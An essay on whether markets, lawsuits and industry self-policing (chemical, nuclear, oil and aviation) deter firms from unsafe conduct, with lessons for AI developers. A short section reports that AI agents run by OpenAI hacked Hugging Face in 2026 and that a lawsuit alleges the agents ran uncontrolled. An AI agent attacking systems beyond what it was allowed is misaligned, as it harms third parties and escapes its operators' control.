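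Even where a reputational penalty exists, it may be too small to deter much. It can be far smaller than in the simple model, where a firm that cheats loses all its future profit. For a firm worth $10 billion, a 2.31 per cent loss in value is $231 million. If regulators caught one offender in ten, the expected loss would be about $23 million, and the firm would gain by skipping any safeguard that cost more than that, unless fines made up the difference.

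In the British cases, firms that harmed third parties faced no market penalty and a smaller legal one. They paid 0.19 per cent of their value, compared with 0.31 per cent, including compensation, for firms that harmed their own customers or investors. A VoxEU column on the study argues that regulators should set much higher penalties when the victims are third parties.

### Crashes and recalls

The measured stock-market losses to airlines after fatal crashes are modest, even though the passengers killed are their customers. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) studied 56 fatal accidents between 1964 and 1987, of which 34 involved pilot error and 22 were not the airline's fault. After pilot-error crashes, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6 per cent on the first day and 2.3 per cent over two days, or $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars.

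Airlines insure their aircraft and their liability to victims, so the direct cost of a crash accounts for little of the fall in an airline's value. But their premiums go up afterwards. Mitchell and Maloney estimated the increase at about $10 million, a third to a half of the fall in value, and attributed the rest of the fall to reputation.

They concluded that the market punishes airlines only for crashes that are their own fault. But share prices also fell after the other 22 crashes, by about half as much, and this estimate is so imprecise that investors may have treated both kinds of crash alike. The conclusion would be encouraging if it were true, since a penalty that hits careful and careless firms alike gives a weaker incentive to be careful.

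Airline passengers react to crashes for a while. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found almost no effect of crashes on demand while the US government regulated fares and routes. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, after deregulation began, they estimated that an airline lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. This estimate was only marginally significant.

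Later figures are similar. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) cites a study of 138 accidents involving US airlines from 1962 to 2003, which found that shares fell by around 2.8 per cent on the first full trading day after a major crash. This is the total fall, with nothing subtracted for legal or insurance costs.

A small fall in an airline's share price after a crash has two possible explanations. Passengers and investors may not care much about safety, or they may already have known that every airline has some risk of a crash, so one crash did not change their view of this airline. In the second case, an airline caught secretly skipping maintenance might still lose a great deal, and the fear of that might be why few of them do it. Event studies of accidents cannot distinguish between these explanations. Scheraga and Ornstein's *Market forces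 and airline safety* takes the pessimistic view, attributing the price movements after crashes to the use of airline shares as short-term investments and arguing that the movements give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

Aircraft makers have occasionally lost much more, but it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from damage to their reputation and how much from regulation. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, shares in its maker, McDonnell Douglas, fell by roughly 10 per cent in four days. They fell by about another 10 per cent when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every DC-10, and recovered at least partly as suspicion moved to faulty maintenance. Investors may have feared a backlash from passengers or an expensive redesign ordered by the regulator. Boeing's 737 MAX, which regulators grounded after two crashes, raises the same difficulty.

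When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, McDonnell Douglas shares moved roughly in line with the market. Barnett, Menighetti and Prete (1990) looked at bookings on 14 routes and found that one in three passengers who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks after the crash. Within eight weeks, bookings had recovered to within 10 per cent of their earlier level.

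Studies disagree about whether product recalls lower share prices. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied drug and car recalls and found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls, and that shareholders in competing firms also lost money. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalyzed the car recalls after correcting what they saw as errors in the data, and found little evidence that the recalls had affected share prices. Such effects are hard to detect for cars because a large carmaker announces many recalls, most of them small relative to the company. The disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on any single event study, including the British one.

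Across these studies, the loss seems to be large when the news leads people who deal with the firm to expect less from it in future. This is slightly different from a rule that investors punish harm to customers. False financial accounts lower these expectations very effectively. A plane crash often doesn't, even though the victims are customers, and a fine for polluting a river hardly ever does.

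### When AI agents hack another company

This rule matters for AI because many of the worst harms would fall on outsiders, and most of a developer's clients would learn little from those harms about how well the model will work for their own business. Evidence from pollution and British finance suggests that legal costs would then make up most of the developer's penalty.

A July 2026 incident is harder to classify. AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The direct victim was another company, but a business that lets OpenAI's agents work inside its own network could reasonably ask whether they might do something similar there. So customers may have learned something about the product they were buying, which they would not from a lapse in money-laundering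 checks.

A public interest law group, rather than customers or investors, sued OpenAI on 29 September after the Hugging Face hack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". In its complaint to a California state court, it alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

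If OpenAI lost the lawsuit, an event study would count the cost as legal, even if the court imposed no fine and OpenAI only had to spend more on controlling its agents. Legal costs may be the more important way of punishing firms that harm outsiders, but they depend on someone being willing to sue, as an advocacy group was here.

An event study is a poor way to find out whether customers punished OpenAI. The method requires a daily share price, which privately held developers do not have. It also works badly for the AI divisions of very large companies. If an incident cost a $2 trillion parent company $5 billion in future business, its shares should fall by 0.25 per cent, which is less than they might move on a day with no news.

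Total revenue can mislead as a measure of whether customers punish unsafe AI developers. A fast-growing developer can lose customers over an incident and still report higher sales than the quarter before. Its growth can also slow because a rival has cut prices or released a better model.

A more careful researcher would compare sales of products that the incident should have affected with sales of products that it should not. Suppose a developer's sales of agents and of chat subscriptions are both growing by 10 per cent a quarter. In the quarter after its agents hack somebody, agent sales grow by 4 per cent and chat subscriptions by 8 per cent. The slowdown in chat suggests that 2 of the 6 points lost in agent growth had some general cause, and the other 4 might be due to the incident. The researcher would still have to check that no rival launched a better agent that quarter, and that customers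 worried about safety did not also cancel their chat subscriptions.

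## How well did chemical and nuclear firms police each other?

Customers and investors rarely punish a firm for harming outsiders, but other firms in its industry may want to, because they share its reputation. American nuclear utilities set out to police each other after an accident in 1979, and chemical companies did the same after another in 1984. Researchers know a good deal about the chemical scheme because US law requires plants to report their toxic releases and serious accidents. The nuclear scheme was much stricter, but its effect is harder to measure.

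### A code without inspectors

On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll between 3,000 and 10,000 and calls the leak the deadliest industrial accident on record.

The chemical industry's reputation in the United States was already falling, and Bhopal made it worse. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A vice president of Dow Chemical later said the industry had learned from Bhopal that even a company with the best record in the world would suffer from another company's accident.

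The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, which Canadian producers started in the mid-1980s, according to *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994). The American manufacturers' association adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. In the late 1990s, the association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' use of products and relations with neighbours.

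The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year on a form that its chief executive signed and no outsider checked.

The association could expel a firm that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

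In practice, the association relied on embarrassment. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that chief executives of leading firms pressed the laggards at quarterly regional meetings. Large firms could also threaten to stop buying from small ones, since chemical companies are each other's best customers, but Barnett and King found only a few anecdotes of such threats.

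Campaigners tested the scheme in 1992 by calling 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the codes required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded and that 17 per cent of those, or about one in ten of all the plants called, answered every question. The association introduced a peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of the law or check emissions. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

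### Members did not pollute less

The scheme still had some chance of working, because managers could learn from each other how to cut waste more cheaply, and some might come to see pollution as a professional failure. But a badly run firm could join so that, after an accident, it could tell a court or a journalist that it had followed accepted practice. Its membership would also make it harder for outsiders to tell good firms from bad ones.

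King and Lenox tested these possibilities with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

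Firms were more likely to be members if they were large, were well known, made mostly chemicals, or polluted more than others in the same line of business. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the study, so it could easily have missed an effect.

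The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the ten years. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. Another possibility is that members reported their releases more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

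Self-selection is a serious problem here because dirtier firms joined, which could hide a real benefit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which affect whether a firm joins a scheme but have no other effect on the result being studied.

An earlier draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with the same title, gives the example of a Dow plant in New Jersey that comes under local pressure to clean up. The pressure makes joining Responsible Care more attractive to Dow. When Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

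In a hypothetical version, 100 Louisiana plants have owners who face pressure in other states, and 60 of these plants are in the scheme. Another 100 plants have owners who face no such pressure, and 20 of them are in the scheme. If the first group pollutes 4 per cent more on average, its 40 extra members must account for the whole difference. They make up 40 per cent of the group, so membership raises a plant's pollution by 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 per cent.

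This reasoning fails if pressure in New Jersey affects Louisiana in some other way. Dow's engineers might develop a cleaner process in New Jersey and use it in both places, which would make the scheme look better than it is. Or Dow might pay for the New Jersey work out of Louisiana's budget, making the scheme look worse. The researchers' other instruments included whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. Using that instrument requires the fairly strong assumption that firms that joined a lobby group in the 1980s did not differ from other firms in unmeasurable ways that affected their later pollution.

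The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions at that rate.

The size of that increase depends on the data and the method. The draft studied air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants, and the uncertainty range for its main estimate ran from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. So it is uncertain whether the scheme made pollution worse. But none of the three analyses, which used different methods or samples, found that it reduced pollution, and the most favourable figure in the draft is a very small improvement.

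### Accidents may have fallen

The same two economists got a more encouraging result when they studied accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. It counted accidents that employers had to report to the federal workplace safety agency because a worker died or at least three were hospitalized, and found only 304.

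Member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 for other plants. But members tended to run more dangerous plants, so the researchers again needed an instrument. They used the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of "hazardous air pollutants", which federal law already required plants to cut. A firm with a high share had to do much of what the pollution code called for anyway, so it could join at little extra cost and gain the publicity.

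This instrument works only if the share has no effect of its own on accidents, after allowing for factors such as plant size and past inspections. The researchers argue that equipment for capturing fumes does little to stop a worker falling or a vessel bursting, and that separate agencies regulate emissions and accidents. But a firm that releases a lot of hazardous gas may run more dangerous processes, which would hide some of the scheme's benefit. It may also modernise its plants when it installs the new equipment, which would exaggerate the benefit.

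The model gives these estimates for member plants, in accidents a year per 100 plants:

| | Without the scheme | With the scheme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents linked to the codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The rows contradict each other, which casts doubt on what the first row implies, that a code without inspectors prevented 69 per cent of accidents. Accidents linked to the codes or to chemical processes are a subset of all reported accidents, so their figure (6.70) cannot be higher than the figure for all accidents (4.31). The first two differences are also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, and the drop in fatal accidents is not significant.

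When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, they found that members had 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. That would be a reduction of a little under a third, which seems much more believable. Based on $26 million in property damage per accident, they estimated savings of $180 million a year.

The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found that membership had no significant effect on accidents. They suggest that the scheme helped mainly in its early years, or that other firms caught up.

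If the scheme reduced accidents but not pollution, the most likely reason is that firms gain more from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. An explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, injures its staff and raises its insurance premiums. Managers can often make one less likely by being more careful, and workers have a strong incentive to help. Cutting pollution tends to require new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the plant. In the 1990s, plants also had to report some chemicals that the law did not restrict.

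Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore describe Responsible Care as an "attention correction device". A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and then face other chief executives may notice problems that were already worth fixing. This would help only with safety measures that pay for themselves.

### The scheme protected the industry's reputation

Responsible Care did better at its other purpose, protecting chemical companies from the consequences of each other's accidents. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal. For each accident, they measured abnormal stock returns over five days for other firms with chemical operations, from a sample of 735.

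A chemical firm that had an accident lost about 1 per cent of its market value on average. Before Bhopal, a typical accident also cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of theirs. That loss to other firms rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after 1989.

Barnett and King tested whether the change came from fading memories of Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain it. The improvement was concentrated in accidents at member firms, which did less damage to other firms than before. Members and non-members were equally exposed to other firms' accidents. Members were therefore paying for a benefit that the whole industry shared, and Barnett and King could not fully explain why members stayed instead of free riding.

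Barnett and King think the scheme worked through communication. Its first code required firms to tell their neighbours about risks, and members gave thousands of plant tours. The association also spent millions on advertising. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said that he no longer had the same fears and that the company's openness mattered to him. Barnett and King did not measure how much any firm communicated, so their explanation is a plausible guess.

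If they are right, people became less alarmed by chemical accidents while members' pollution records improved no faster than other firms'. Accidents may have become rarer, which would justify some of that reassurance. But the reassurance also weakened the pressure that had created the scheme, because a firm has less reason to police other firms once their accidents no longer hurt its share price.

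### Outside auditors arrive

An early version of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the scheme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Critics also still complained that nobody checked the members. The association replaced the codes with a management system and required every member to have it certified by an independent auditor. The rule took effect in 2005. Firms had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits and had to renew the certificate every three years.

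This let researchers test whether the lack of outside checks had been the problem. They compared how members and non-members changed after 2005, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019, published version) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

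The accident result is less informative than the pollution result because serious accidents are rare. In the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues, which used a somewhat larger sample, member plants had only about 55 accidents in 16 years. At that rate they would have had about 20 in the six years after 2005. If certification had prevented a quarter of them, the number would have fallen by five, which could easily happen by chance. Plants report emissions every year, so a large effect on pollution would have been much easier to see.

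The result on emissions was poor partly because auditors checked that a firm had a system for setting and reviewing its goals but did not limit its emissions, so a firm could pass with modest goals. Viswanathan and colleagues found that certification reduced injuries at American workplaces, even though auditors there also checked procedures. But those workplaces had chosen to seek a certificate specifically for safety, whereas chemical firms had to be certified to stay in their trade association. Auditors may also go easy on the firms that pay them, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments.

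Gunningham argued in 1994 that Responsible Care would need oversight from government and other outsiders. He thought large multinationals had good reasons to make the scheme work, because they could not hide a disaster or separate their names from it, but that smaller firms had less to lose and all firms faced pressure for short-term profit. King and Lenox reached a similar conclusion from their data. They suggested that such a scheme needs penalties, imposed by people who are independent of the industry and informed enough to judge a firm's performance.

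### Hostages of each other

The nuclear industry came closer to meeting those conditions. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Share prices fell across the electricity industry, and the public lost trust in all the utilities, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. Before the end of the year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman explained why by saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this remark.

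INPO sends a team to each nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who can recognize a well-run control room and know where a badly run plant is likely to cut corners. The team spends days watching people work, rather than only checking that written procedures exist. INPO then discusses the findings with the utility's senior managers and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

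The public does not see INPO's ratings, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which its president showed chief executives how every utility had scored, by name. A chief executive with a bad rating had to sit among the people whose businesses he was endangering. The utilities' jointly owned insurer also took the ratings into account when it set premiums.

Chemical executives also met to compare their progress, but that progress was self-assessed. INPO's ratings came from people who had inspected the plant, so a utility could not raise its score by assessing itself more generously. Secrecy may also have helped, because plant staff could admit mistakes to an inspector without the press reporting them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the ratings are reliable.

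INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut a plant down. Rees called the agency the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the agency, which in one case inspected the plant and ordered it to close. Although INPO rarely did this, utilities knew that it could.

The nuclear industry was also easier to police than the chemical industry because it had far fewer companies and they hardly competed. A utility usually had a monopoly in its area and charged prices that state regulators approved, so it could often recover the cost of extra training or maintenance from its customers. In terms of the promise-keeping model, INPO's inspections raised the chance of catching a careless firm, and price regulation reduced what a firm could gain by being careless.

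### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO could do and how long it could take. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down.

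In an assessment sent to the utility in early 1988, INPO's president blamed senior management for the plant's condition and called its operation an embarrassment to the industry. The utility's chairman and its president both left within months. The plant did not restart until 1989.

INPO helped to remove the head of a member company, which few trade associations have ever done. But peer pressure had failed at Peach Bottom for several years, and INPO succeeded only after the government closed the plant. By then the utility was paying for replacement electricity and needed to convince the regulator that it had changed. INPO supplied a detailed, believable account of what was wrong, and the shutdown gave the company's directors a reason to act on it.

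Neither INPO nor government inspectors caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in time. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was never designed for the purpose, held back the high-pressure cooling water at that spot. The corrosion had been going on for years, and teams from both bodies had visited the plant during that time.

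In late 2001 the regulator's staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the owner objected and the agency let it run until mid-February. Davis-Besse is therefore evidence against the whole system, not only INPO. Having two sets of inspectors is less useful if both rely on the plant's owner to tell them about a leak.

Rees judged INPO highly successful at making nuclear accidents less likely. The industry's record improved a great deal after 1979, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s. But around the same time, the Three Mile Island accident also led the government to tighten its rules and frightened managers who might have become more careful even without INPO.

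Researchers cannot separate these causes as they tried to with chemicals. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries, nearly every firm tends to join a scheme at once, which leaves no outsiders to compare with the members. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, and the regulator covered every plant too, so no plants had only one of the two. The case for INPO rests mainly on interviews, episodes like Peach Bottom, and the fact that its methods make sense. This evidence is weaker than that from the chemical studies, though more encouraging.

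### Why the oil industry could not simply copy INPO

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started the largest oil spill in American waters. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the presidential commission that investigated the disaster asked how other dangerous industries had become safer (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011).

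The American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's main trade association, had written voluntary standards for offshore drilling for decades, and the government had turned many of them into regulations. But the institute was also the industry's chief lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning rules that almost every operator could already meet. Because the government relied on these standards, its own rules were weak too. No meaningful federal regulation covered how to test the cement in a deepwater well, and a cement failure was one of the causes of the blowout.

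The institute preferred voluntary practices and had also spent years resisting a rule requiring every company to show that it had a complete system for managing safety. The American government announced the rule only in September 2010, after the spill, although Britain had taken a similar approach almost two decades earlier. Many of the same companies drilled in both American and European waters, yet between 2004 and 2009 workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. The danger of the job cannot explain all of that gap, which the commission attributed to differences in regulation and safety culture.

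BP's record also shows how a firm can pursue safety sincerely and measure the wrong thing. The company reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and it had a major pipeline leak in Alaska. Investigators of the explosion found that managers had tracked slips, sprains and other personal injuries but had paid too little attention to the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. A voluntary scheme that rewarded low injury rates would have given BP good marks.

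The commission's staff proposed a safety body like INPO for offshore drilling. It would carry out independent audits, have the power to reward and punish companies, and not be run by a lobby group such as the American Petroleum Institute (Insurance Journal, 2010). The commission's final report called the institute "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" (quoted in Oil Change International, *API is compromised says deepwater report*). Even the industry's trade press, in Oil & Gas Journal's editorial *The spill report*, said that a self-policing body working alongside government regulation deserved serious attention.

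INPO does not lobby; the nuclear industry has a separate association for that. The chemical manufacturers' association, like the petroleum institute, did lobby. Its founders had set it up to protect members from harmful regulation. A lobbying group has to keep as many members as possible happy, and strict safety rules upset the members that most need them. It also has to argue that the industry is already safe, which makes it awkward to publish evidence that parts of it are not.

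Separating the two jobs would not give drillers the other advantages that nuclear utilities had. Oil companies compete, gain directly from finishing a well sooner, and depend heavily on contractors. BP was in charge of the Deepwater Horizon's well, but Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. The commission found that all three made serious mistakes. An inspector can hold one utility responsible for what happens at a nuclear plant, while each company on a drilling rig can say that another was responsible for the decision.

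In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, and it put the centre inside the American Petroleum Institute.

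## What do voluntary programmes contribute to aviation safety?

Airlines and aircraft makers added voluntary standards to some of the strictest safety law in any industry, whereas the oil industry wrote its voluntary standards for offshore drilling where the law required little. An American manufacturer cannot sell a new aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, and an airline needs a certificate from the same agency before it can carry passengers. When an aircraft crashes, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot punish anyone or change a rule.

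Flying has become extremely safe under this system. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Worldwide, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in the five years to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016. The voluntary programmes account for only part of this safety record, because aircraft, air traffic control and regulation were improving too.

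### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to the investigation of the TWA crash, which exposed this lack of sharing.

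ASRS opened in April 1976 and has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, an aviation training site. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else who sees a hazard can submit a report. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA removes the names of people and companies from the reports, looks for patterns and sends alerts.

NASA runs ASRS, rather than the FAA, because a pilot who has broken a rule would be unwise to tell the agency that can suspend their licence. NASA understands aviation but has no power over pilots. Under FAA guidance, the FAA will not ask for the reports and NASA will not hand them over, except those about accidents or crimes.

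Pilots also benefit from reporting. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within 10 days. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* lists the other conditions, including that the violation was accidental and that the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. According to AOPA, pilots often file a report to obtain this waiver, so the system does not depend on their public spirit. However, the number of reports cannot be used to measure safety, since a rise could mean more mistakes or more people willing to admit them.

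### What airlines learn from ordinary flights

Airlines run a similar scheme themselves, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Employees report problems to their company and the FAA, and neither will use an accepted report to punish them, according to the FAA's *Safety Management System (SMS) and Voluntary Safety Programs*. The FAA, the company and usually a union then agree on a remedy, such as retraining. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate disregard for safety. Aero Crew News' *Searching for Safety in the Airline Industry Part Two* credits ASAP reports with improvements to runway markings, lighting and arrival procedures.

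Crews can only report what they notice, so airlines also analyse the data that aircraft record on routine flights, under another voluntary programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). For example, if many crews descend too steeply towards the same airport, the airline can change the procedure before a crash happens.

Pilots had reason to fear this kind of monitoring. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the FAA, the airlines and the pilots' unions spent about ten years working out legal protections before the FAA issued its guidance in 2004. The FAA sees combined data without names. Joining is voluntary, but pilots accept the programme partly because the law limits what the FAA can do with their data.

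The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, uses this kind of information to choose safety measures. Its members study past accidents, estimate how much each possible measure would reduce risk, and agree who will carry it out. One completed project, *SE010*, set up a way to use FOQA and ASAP data with names removed to find problems before they cause an accident.

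The team's original goal was to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 per cent in about ten years. The FAA later said the risk had fallen by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, and credited new aircraft and regulations as well as the team. Some of the team's measures became compulsory, including equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

Accident rates were falling long before the team existed. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Her estimates imply that accident rates fell by about 7 per cent a year, after allowing for differences in the airlines' finances, routes and experience. At that pace, the rate halves in about ten years. The comparison is rough because Rose counted all accidents, fatal or not, but it suggests the team should not get credit for the whole 83 per cent.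 The 83 per cent fall was still faster than the old trend, so something probably changed.

### The airlines' own audit

IATA runs an audit called IOSA, which is voluntary but required for IATA membership. Auditors check an airline's operations against 916 standards. In May 2026, 449 airlines were on the register of those that had passed, including 94 non-members, according to IATA's *Fact Sheet Safety Audits* (2026). IATA says the audit's standards improve safety and cites the lower accident rate of registered airlines.

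| Airlines, 2025 | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| On the IOSA register | 30 | 0.98 |
| Not on the register | 21 | 2.55 |

Self-selection could explain much of this gap. An airline that passes the audit is more likely to be large, to fly newer aircraft and to come from a country with a strict regulator. Any of these could make it safer even without the audit.

IATA's own figures give reason to doubt the audit's safety benefit. Its members had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 3.09 for all other airlines. Together with IATA's accident counts, these rates imply that members had about 21 accidents in 29 million flights. If every member was on the register, then the other 9 accidents among registered airlines happened to non-members, in only about 1.4 million flights. That is roughly 6 per million, more than twice the rate of airlines that had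 not passed the audit.

Nine accidents in one year are too few to show that the audit fails. These airlines may fly in difficult places, and the audit may still have made them safer. But the low accident rate for registered airlines as a whole seems to come from IATA's members, most of which were probably well run to begin with.

### Do competition and thin profits make flying less safe?

Airlines seldom advertise that they are safer than their rivals. In theory some airlines should offer extra safety at a higher price, but Savage argues that market failures prevent this and leave mainstream airlines with similar levels of safety. If passengers choose mainly by price, an airline short of money may be tempted to spend less on maintenance or training.

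Rose tested this by comparing each airline's accidents with its operating profit margin in the previous year. Using the earlier year's margin avoids mistaking losses caused by a crash for a cause of the crash. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The result was only weakly significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This makes it less likely that good management explains both the higher profits and the fewer accidents.

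The link was strongest for small airlines, where the same rise in the margin went with about 14 to 19 per cent fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money in bad years, or that the FAA watches them more closely. The accident data were too sparse to prove that the groups differed, but data on less serious incidents in the 1980s showed a clear difference.

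A later study by Peter Madsen, covering 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, found a different pattern. According to BYU, his university, airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and had more accidents when they were close to their profit targets. One possible explanation is that managers are most tempted to make small savings when these could decide whether the airline hits its target. A manager facing a huge loss gains little from postponing some training.

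Both studies suggest that financial pressure affects safety, though they differ on when it is most dangerous. Neither suggests that competition has had a dramatic effect. Rose found no rise in accident risk after deregulation began in 1978, which may be because government safety rules remained in force.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Manufacturers face commercial pressure too, and the FAA relies on them heavily. It has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so for more than 50 years it has let company employees do some of the approvals on its behalf. Boeing pays its "authorized representatives", but they have a duty to act for the FAA. The rules are law, but delegated certification, like a voluntary standard, depends on firms to check themselves honestly.

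In 2005 the FAA created a programme that gave this authority to whole organisations. A government inspector general warned in 2012 that the programme had greatly reduced the agency's role in choosing who did the work. The FAA meant to handle the certification of new or dangerous features itself. On the 737 MAX, it first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

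The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing developed the 737 MAX under intense commercial pressure. In December 2010 its rival Airbus launched the A320neo, which Airbus said would use up to 15 per cent less fuel. The next month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that the company would probably respond by designing a completely new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which would be quicker and cost about $3 billion rather than $10 billion.

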